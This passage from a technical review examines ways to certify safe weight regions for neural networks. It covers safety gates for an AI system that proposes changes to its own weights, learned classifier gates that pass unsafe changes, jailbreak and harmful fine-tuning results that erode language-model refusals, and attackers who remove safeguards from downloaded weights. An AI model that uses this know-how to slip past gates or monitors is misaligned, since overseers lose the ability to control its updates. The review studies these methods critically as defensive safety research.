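| CIFAR-10, same two outputs for every task | 69.2 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ten separate classes | 15.6 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 neurons. For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues used AlexNet, an older and deeper image classifier, because their method can't handle batch normalization, a standard component whose stored averages change unpredictably during later training. In the two harder settings, InterContiNet improved on plain gradient descent much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The guarantees apply only to the training examples, since the program calculates them from those examples.

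### Searching for a large region

InterContiNet stops at the first box that meets its threshold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for the largest box T whose worst-case error is at most δ, by searching for a saddle point of

size(T) + λ(δ − worst-case error of T)

Gradient steps widen the box. While the error is above δ, the multiplier λ rises and pushes the box's limits back in. An error count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search uses the predicted probability of the right class instead. The program then checks the finished box with the true error count, so a poor search can produce a small or useless box but not a false certificate.

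The largest boxes were not the best for learning the next task. In one run, box size kept increasing for 1,000 steps, but the most useful boxes appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suspect that the search enlarges boxes by widening the intervals for weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stay almost fixed. They therefore save a box every few steps and later project the weights onto the nearest one, or onto the one with the lowest loss on the current batch. After each new task, they compute another box and keep the weights in the intersection of all of them.

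A specification about future examples also requires a correction for the finite number of examples checked. With N independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

√(log(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at most β. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.01 this is 4.8 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90 per cent accuracy requires a measured worst-case accuracy of 94.8 per cent. Chebyshev's inequality, which they also give, would require up to 15.8 points. If one applies the correction to the worst-case errors, it covers every network in the box at once, as long as neither the training nor the search used those 1,000 examples. If ten saved boxes must all be valid, each gets a tenth of the failure probability, and the correction rises to 5.9 points.

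### Which layers could change

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task:

| Experiment | Weights certified and updated | Result compared with methods without guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | A whole small network: two convolutional layers of 8 channels and an output layer | Similar accuracy, with a guaranteed minimum |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | Only the classifier on top of a pre-trained ResNet18 | Similar overall, and better when all tasks share two outputs |
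| Hate-speech detection | One linear layer on fixed text embeddings from five models | Sometimes slightly worse on the new data, sometimes equal or better |
| Sentiment in several languages | One linear layer on fixed text embeddings | Comparable, occasionally better |

In the hate-speech experiment, the linear layer was trained on one collection of online comments, certified to have a minimum accuracy on that collection, and then updated on five others. The sentiment experiment started from a classifier for English reviews. In both experiments, the certified minimum accuracy on the original task was well above a trivial level.

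Restricting the updates to one linear layer removes most of the difficulty. Each class score is then linear in its own weights, so the interval bounds are exact for any single example. The only remaining looseness comes from combining examples, whose worst-case weights may differ. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model's internal layers can be certified, although those layers did most of the computation that produced the embeddings.

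When the whole network could change, the box could block learning. On Split-MNIST with separate classes, accuracy on the second task was 20 per cent with an unmodified search. It rose to 73 per cent when the program used some data from the second task in advance to choose which 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze. Freezing most weights reduces the slack and gives the few important weights more room to change. Without data from the future task, the best accuracy was 39 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain gradient descent and 70 for InterContiNet.

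Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a language model could use such a region to let customers fine-tune the model without losing its safeguards. The publisher can enforce the projection if it runs the fine-tuning itself, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the projection out.

### Balls and Lipschitz constants

A ball is simpler still, since checking whether a proposal lies in it takes a single distance calculation. Arsenios Scrivens uses balls as gates for an AI system that proposes changes to its own weights. Suppose the current weights θ₀ have a safety margin m, for example the smallest distance between a robot and any obstacle over a fixed set of test journeys. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the robot's path by at most Ld, then all weights closer to θ₀ than

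r = m/L

are safe on those journeys.

L has to bound the length of the gradient throughout the ball, not just at its center. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, with the limit ab ≤ 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and the gradient of ab has length √2. Using L = √2 gives r = 0.354, which is too large because the nearest weights with ab = 1.5 are only 0.318 away. The gradient gets longer as the weights grow, and its length can reach √2 + r in a ball of radius r. Using L = √2 + r and solving r(√2 + r) = 0.5 gives a valid radius of 0.293.

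Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, calculated radii for small recurrent networks that steer a simulated point robot around three obstacles. The table shows four of the seven sizes:

| Weights | Margin | Analytical L | Radius m/L | Radius with L estimated from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 53.6 | 0.0090 | 0.063 |
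| 240 | 0.292 | 141 | 0.0021 | 0.026 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 1,849 | 0.00017 | 0.035 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 6,533 | 0.00003 | 0.024 |

Scrivens describes the analytical radii as provable. They come from an equation for how sensitive the robot's path is to each weight. A complete proof would also have to bound that sensitivity at every point of the ball, which the paper's short derivation does not do. Even if the radii are correct, they become tiny. If the change is spread evenly over 17,408 weights, the last radius allows each weight to change by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is close to the precision of a 32-bit floating-point number near 1.

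Chaining balls together lets training go further. When the weights reach the edge of a ball, the program measures the margin again at the best weights found so far, estimates a new constant and draws a new ball around those weights. In the two-weight network, moving to the edge of the first ball along the line a = b gives ab = 1.457. The margin there is 0.043, so the next valid radius is only 0.025. Repeating this brings the weights closer and closer to ab = 1.5 without crossing it.

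Scrivens found the same shrinkage in the obstacle course. Over ten balls, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050, while the controller's score rose by about 10 per cent. On a simulated robot arm, the safety threshold was a minimum reward, so learning increased the margin, and the radius grew from 0.074 to 0.78.

These chains used constants estimated from random changes to the weights and multiplied by 2.5 as a precaution. With obstacles added to the robot arm's workspace, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks, which a correct constant and margin would have made impossible. Sampling can miss the directions in which the path changes fastest, and the factor of 2.5 did not always compensate. SCPO, described above, has the same problem with its estimated curvature.

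### An impossibility theorem for classifier gates

The usual alternative to a certificate is a gate that learns to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that such gates must fail in the long run. Let s be the share of safe changes that a gate accepts and u the share of unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that the two kinds overlap: any set of feature values that has zero probability for unsafe changes must also have zero probability for safe ones. Under this assumption and a technical condition on how the likelihood ratio is distributed, Hölder's inequality gives

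s ≤ Cuᵝ, with 0 < β < 1

for some constant C. A gate that is to have a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change needs values of u with a finite sum over all steps. If u falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ with p > 1, where n is the number of the step, the sum of s is finite too, so the gate eventually stops accepting improvements.

For example, suppose the gate's only input is a number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 1 higher for safe changes than for unsafe ones. The best gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes accepts only 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens notes an exception for slower schedules such as u = 1/(n log² n). The sum of u over n is then finite, but the corresponding sum for safe changes can be infinite, so a classifier can satisfy both conditions.

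The argument depends mostly on the overlap assumption, which fails whenever a certified ball exists. The ball contains only safe weights, so unsafe changes have zero probability of landing in it, while random safe changes have a positive probability. A classifier that takes all the weights as input could learn to accept exactly this ball. The theorem therefore applies to gates whose only inputs are summary features in which safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere, and it does not establish a general difference between learned gates and certificates.

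In the experiments, Scrivens tested eighteen classifier gates on the controller with 240 weights, and all of them accepted unsafe changes. One was a neural network that had classified its training data perfectly. Three gates ran for 500 steps:

| Gate | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Same network, retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
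| CBF with an adaptive boundary estimate | 9% | 5% |

The gate based on a control barrier function accepted unsafe changes more readily than safe ones, so it did worse than random choice. Its boundary was estimated from samples, with no proof that the barrier inequality held, so this result does not contradict the theorems about barrier functions.

The ball accepted 500 changes out of 500 with no errors, but these changes were much smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, of which about 19 per cent were safe. Scrivens reduced the standard deviation to 0.00033 for the ball. All 200 changes sampled inside the ball were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would probably have scored just as well on steps this small. The radius of 0.0073 in this test also came from an estimated constant.

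Scrivens ran one comparison with matched steps. At a standard deviation of 0.01, a change to 240 weights typically has a length of 0.155, about 21 times the radius of the certified ball, and the ball check accepted no changes. A safety shield that ran the full simulation for each proposed change accepted 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones. Each simulation check took 410 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for the ball check. The ball is mainly useful for avoiding simulations when steps are already small.

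### Fine-tuning a language model

In the largest experiment, Scrivens used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which had 1.26 million weights in this case. Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. Each of the other 42 triggered a test with ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every time, so the program drew a new ball around the new weights after each test. The training loss fell from 9.64 to 1.75.

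When Scrivens repeated the run with fifty prompts in five categories, the ball accepted a similar share of steps, 151 of 200. But the model failed 20 of the 49 tests and still mishandled one of the fifty prompts at the end of the run. The clean record of the first run was therefore due in large part to the small number of prompts. Scrivens presents both runs as a test of the mechanism rather than the prompts, but the results also leave doubt about the mechanism.

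One reason is that the Lipschitz constant was again an estimate, multiplied by 5. Another is that the margin appears to be the share of prompts that the model handles safely, which was 1.0 in the first run and 0.98 at the end of the second. With fifty prompts, this share can only change in jumps of 0.02, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and dividing the share by an estimated constant doesn't give a safe distance.

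An earlier test on GPT-2, a much smaller language model, avoided this problem by defining safety as staying within a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it.

The theoretical paper also derives a constant for transformers under LoRA. A change in one layer passes through all the later layers, so its effect has to be multiplied by their Lipschitz constants. If each layer could double a disturbance, the factor for the first of 28 layers would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Scrivens reports that 2.3 training steps would fit in the ball for a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B. However, the published radii for all four models match a margin of 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by the constant of a single layer, so they seem to omit the later layers' constants, and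 a valid ball could be far smaller.

### Bounding every possible training run

The methods above fix a region first and then force training to stay in it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the training run and calculates everywhere the weights could end up if someone altered the data within set limits. The proof therefore depends on the training rule again, and the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate must be fixed in advance.

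The calculation begins with a box of zero width around the starting weights. At each training step, interval arithmetic bounds every example's gradient over the whole box by carrying intervals through the forward and backward passes. The program combines these bounds to account for the permitted changes to the data, then moves and widens the box accordingly. The last box contains the final weights of every permitted run, and the earlier boxes contain the intermediate weights. If every box lies in a safe set, no permitted run can leave that set, so no projection is necessary.

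The rule for combining the gradients depends on how the data may be altered. If someone may remove up to n examples from a batch, the average gradient for any one weight is largest when the n examples with the smallest gradients are missing. If someone may replace up to n examples with arbitrary ones, a single new example could have a gradient of any size, so the training program has to clip each gradient component to between −κ and κ. The n replacements then add at most nκ to the sum. Both rules treat every weight separately, which makes the box larger than necessary because the worst examples for one weight are usually not the worst for another.

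Interval arithmetic also loses the stabilizing effect of training. Consider a single weight w with the loss ½(w − y)², where the target y may be wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. The true rule is

w(new) = (1 − η)w + ηy

so old errors shrink by a factor of 1 − η, and w is never off by more than 0.01. Interval arithmetic calculates w − η(w − y) as if the two copies of w could differ, and widens the old interval by a factor of 1 + η. With η = 0.1, the calculated error after 50 steps is 1.16, over a hundred times the true one.

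The gap was also large on a classifier with ten weights, trained on 128 points, one of them possibly mislabeled. Interval arithmetic gave a box with a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. Encoding the whole training run exactly as one optimization problem, with binary variables for each neuron and label, reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Sosnin and colleagues checked the exact box against every possible label change and found that each of its limits was reached by at least one change. The exact problem contains a copy of all the weights for every training step, so it does not scale to large networks.

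The larger experiments used intervals, big batches and short runs. In one, a network that had learned to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones had only its last layer fine-tuned on a disease it had not seen before. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the new class. The guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning only when about 600 labels per batch could be tampered with. Another experiment, on a steering task for self-driving cars, also kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained only the later ones.

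On MNIST, the method computed its guarantees against false labels in a few seconds. An older approach that trains 3,000 separate models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

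## From safe weights to safe behaviour

People who use a language model care whether it answers truthfully and refuses to help with a crime. A proof that h(θ) ≥ 0 throughout training is useful to them only if h tracks such properties. One line of algebra connected the weights to the output in the two-weight network, but for a language model somebody has to choose a measurable substitute for good behaviour.

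### What h would have to measure

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, made such a choice and applied a barrier condition to the fine-tuning of language models. They use 5,000 prompts paired with safe answers. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which the model's loss on the i-th answer has risen since fine-tuning began. At most 5 per cent of the answers may have a Δᵢ above 0.1. Since a count of violations has no useful gradient, they replace it with a ramp:

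h(θ) = 0.05 − average of max(1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1), 0)

Each answer with Δᵢ above 0.1 adds more than 1 to the sum being averaged, so h ≥ 0 implies the 5 per cent limit. With these settings, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0), so the constraint also keeps the average rise in loss at or below 0.005, counting improvements as zero.

The update is the closed form from safe gradient flow with α = 1/η, so it only requires the next weights to be safe under a linear approximation of h. The invariance proof requires exact values of h and ∇h, but the program estimates both from random batches. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that noise in these estimates can cause violations and suggest adding a margin.

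In their main experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows how often a classifier flagged the response to 700 new harmful prompts when the other half taught sentiment classification:

| Model | Original | After safety tuning | After plain fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
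| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

Constrained fine-tuning kept each model's level of harmful responses close to where it was after safety tuning. But that level was high, and for two of the three models safety tuning had raised it, even though it trained them on the same 5,000 safe answers that define h. A lower loss on those answers can therefore occur alongside more harmful responses to other prompts, so the loss is a poor proxy for safe behaviour.

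One could instead let an AI judge read the model's responses and define h by the share it calls unsafe. The result then depends on the judge. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, report these unsafe rates for three versions of the open model OLMo 3:

| Version | Claude Haiku | GPT | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 33% | 28% |
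| After reinforcement learning on general tasks | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 46% | 41% | 20% |

If the specification is "no less safe than the base model", the general version fails according to only one of the three judges, Haiku, and the mathematics version fails according to only GPT. Each judge is consistent when it grades the same text again, so averaging repeated grades doesn't remove the disagreement. The judges ranked a larger set of checkpoints similarly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but a safe set needs a threshold as well as a ranking.

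The measured rate can also vary between runs with the same weights. Latif and colleagues evaluated one model twice on the same 200 prompts, with settings that should always pick the most likely next token. The judge labelled 20 responses unsafe the first time and 11 the second. Tiny rounding differences could have caused this by changing one token and, as a result, the rest of the response. An h based on such a test is therefore a noisy estimate.

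A refusal requirement also needs to be paired with a requirement to answer harmless requests. A model that refuses everything passes any test of harmful requests, just as a = b = 0 satisfies every upper limit on the size of the two-weight network's output. Honesty is even harder to specify, because a test with known answers can be used to count false statements but can't be used to distinguish mistakes from deception. That requires knowing what the model internally represents as true, and there is no agreed formula for extracting this from the weights.

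### Inputs outside the test set

Limiting how much the model's responses may change gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which judge decides what is unsafe. Latif and colleagues note that if the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the new and old models' responses is at most κ, the share of responses that any given judge calls unsafe changes by at most √(κ/2). With κ = 0.02, this is 10 percentage points. The bound holds only for the distribution of prompts on which κ was measured. In their training runs, every prompt came with a safety instruction, so the small divergences they recorded don't bound the change for users who leave the instruction out.

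The same weights can give very different results on other prompts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that LLaMA2-7B-chat complied with about 0.2 per cent of 520 plainly harmful requests, but that four of six adversarially written prompts succeeded against it. Those six came from a collection of attacks that had already worked on this model, so the success rate isn't typical, but it is enough to disprove a claim that the model is safe on all inputs. The statistical corrections for finite samples described earlier don't help here, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from the test distribution.

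No one can test every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. A proof would have to cover them all at once, but in large networks the interval bounds described earlier become too loose and the exact checks too slow. A language model also feeds each token it generates back in as input, so a bound on a 200-token response has to hold over 200 passes through the network. If a judge network defines "harmful", the proof has to cover the judge too. A weight-space certificate would have to establish all of this for every θ in the region.

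*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls full certification over tokens intractable and offers an approximate argument instead. The first layer turns each token into a vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, so a small change to the vector has the same effect as some small change to the matrix. A model that tolerates small changes to the matrix should therefore also tolerate small changes to the vector. This covers swaps between near-identical tokens, such as a word with and without a leading space, but few other swaps.

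### The safety basin

Researchers can measure how far the weights can safely move even when they can't prove it. Peng and colleagues took four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and moved each one along random directions, scaling the movement to the size of each layer. At every point they sent the model 80 harmful requests and searched the responses for typical refusal phrases. The refusal rate stayed almost constant near the original weights and dropped abruptly farther out. They named the region where the rate stayed almost constant the safety basin.

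Fine-tuning can quickly move a model out of the basin. After training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2-7B-chat complied with 90 per cent of the 80 requests, up from almost none. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, the model stayed in the basin and continued to refuse the requests.

Chen and colleagues extended the measurements to mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and found basins there too when they scored each response as right or wrong. (Scores based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly instead.) The basins were wider in larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B they also compared the size of the basin with the distances that fine-tuning covers:

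| Movement of the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Basin radius in a random direction | 251 |
| To an official fine-tuned version of the model | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Radius with a guarantee | 0.01 |

The fine-tuning run on harmful data ended far inside the nominal radius, even though training on such data quickly makes models refuse far less often. Chen and colleagues write that all common fine-tuning runs stay within the basin, but their list includes a related mathematics model at a distance of 359.

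The radius is misleading because a random direction spreads the movement over all 7 billion weights. Each weight changes by about 0.003, and the movement along any one fixed direction is typically also about 0.003. Moving 251 units in a random direction therefore gives almost no information about the effect of moving even one unit in a direction that matters for refusals. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, performance collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. *AsFT* (2025) defines the safety basin formally but uses two random directions, so its definition has the same gap. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) measures how much a safety score changes per unit of movement along a chosen direction. This gives more information about that direction, but a certificate needs a bound for all directions.

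The guaranteed radius in the table comes from a different argument, randomized smoothing. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be the model's average safety score under this noise. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d, the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over the noise gives the score a finite Lipschitz constant, at most 0.4/σ, whatever the network looks like inside. The pass rate in the ball experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lacked exactly this.

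The guarantee holds for any fine-tuning data, including harmful data. But it covers only the noisy model's score on one benchmark, with p estimated from samples, and it weakens quickly with distance. For σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed score is at least 61 per cent at a distance of 0.003, but only 2 per cent at 0.01. A distance of 0.01 spread evenly across the weights changes each one by about 10⁻⁷. Every fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues list moved the weights farther than 0.01.

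Training can widen the basin. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout pretraining, later fine-tuning raised its loss on the original text by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained in the usual way.

Avoiding the sensitive directions at the start of fine-tuning may not be enough to keep a model safe. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse a run whose first steps are at right angles to all the directions that affect safety in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Under their assumptions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards those directions, so movement along them grows like t², where t is training time. The damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, or like t⁴, so doubling a short training time multiplies the damage by 16. The main version of the theory assumes that the starting model is perfectly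 optimized for the safety behaviour in question.

Springer and colleagues conclude that first-order constraints can't protect a model because they describe only the starting point. This objection is strong against methods that fix the forbidden directions in advance, but weaker against a barrier condition, which recalculates h and ∇h at every step and so reflects damage as it accumulates. In continuous time, the weights could not cross h = 0 even along a curved path, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. With finite steps, curvature can still carry them across.

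### Barriers on hidden states

Behaviour depends on inputs as well as weights, so some researchers apply the barrier to the model's activations while it generates an answer. *BARRIERSTEER* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and constrains the hidden state zₜ, the vector of activations at one middle layer for the latest token, t. Each time step is now one token, so the velocity is zₜ − zₜ₋₁.

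No formula for a safe hidden state exists, so Tran and colleagues learn one. They collect hidden states from responses labelled safe or unsafe, and every token in a response gets the label of the whole. Then they train four small networks b₁ to b₄ so that all four are non-negative on safe states and at least one is negative on unsafe states. During generation, the program looks for the velocity u closest to zₜ − zₜ₋₁ that satisfies

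∇bₖ·u ≥ −αbₖ for every k

with bₖ and its gradient evaluated at zₜ₋₁. It replaces the hidden state with zₜ₋₁ + u, and the remaining layers compute the next token from that. This is the program from safe gradient flow with hidden states in place of weights. A faster version merges the barriers into one smooth function, as described earlier for constraints on weights, and takes about 6 milliseconds per token.

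Tran and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of attack, using 80 harmful behaviours that they had kept out of the barriers' training data:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, original | With barriers | School mathematics score, original | With barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 1.1% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 0.4% | 20.9% | 17.3% |
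| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 24.9% | 9.7% |

The mathematics scores of Gemma-2-9b and Ministral-8B barely changed, but Llama2-7B lost about a sixth of its score and Qwen2-1.5B lost more than half. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most about one point.

These are good results, but the invariance theorem explains only part of them. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the attack success rate from 5 per cent to zero. A larger α loosens the barrier inequality inside the safe set and requires a stronger correction only outside it, so much of the benefit probably comes from pulling back states that have already left the set. The proof also assumes that states move continuously, but hidden states jump from token to token. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that language models are "not true dynamical systems".

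Safety also depends on the learned set. In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Enforcing all of them reduced unsafe responses from 22.8 to 1.8 per cent, but enforcing only the two most violated barriers at each step left 10.6 per cent of responses unsafe. A kind of harm missing from the labels may have no barrier. Tran and colleagues also stress that the guarantee covers hidden states and not the text, so a state inside the learned set can still produce a harmful sentence.

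The two-weight network shows how this protection differs from a weight-space certificate. Its hidden state is bx. If a = 1 and a barrier keeps |bx| at or below 1, the output stays between −1 and 1, even for x = 1000. But if further training raises a to 3, the same barrier allows an output of 3. The weight constraint |ab| ≤ 1.5 gives a bound that holds through any training that respects the constraint, but at x = 1000 the output can be 1,500. A hidden-state barrier responds to unexpected inputs, but it belongs to one set of weights, so a developer would have to check or relearn it after each update. A weight-space certificate covers a whole region of weights, but usually for a fixed list of inputs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only weights or only activations leaves a way around the constraint, and proposes limiting both during fine-tuning.

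### Who does the training

A guarantee built into the update rule holds only when training uses that rule. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it with ordinary gradient descent or run it without hidden-state barriers.

Some researchers therefore try to make harmful fine-tuning slow, whoever does it, by building resistance into the released weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that this can work when nobody is trying to defeat it, but that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can defeat a broad class of such methods, including their own.

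Rosati and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from accidental misuse, and accidents are common enough to justify certificates for developers who want to control their own updates. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on a harmless instruction data set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Neither a developer who wants to prevent this nor a publisher that runs the fine-tuning for its customers has a reason to bypass the constraint. But in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, where half the data was harmful, the constraint roughly doubled the time per step. Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on school mathematics was 27 per cent with the constraint and 63 per cent without it.
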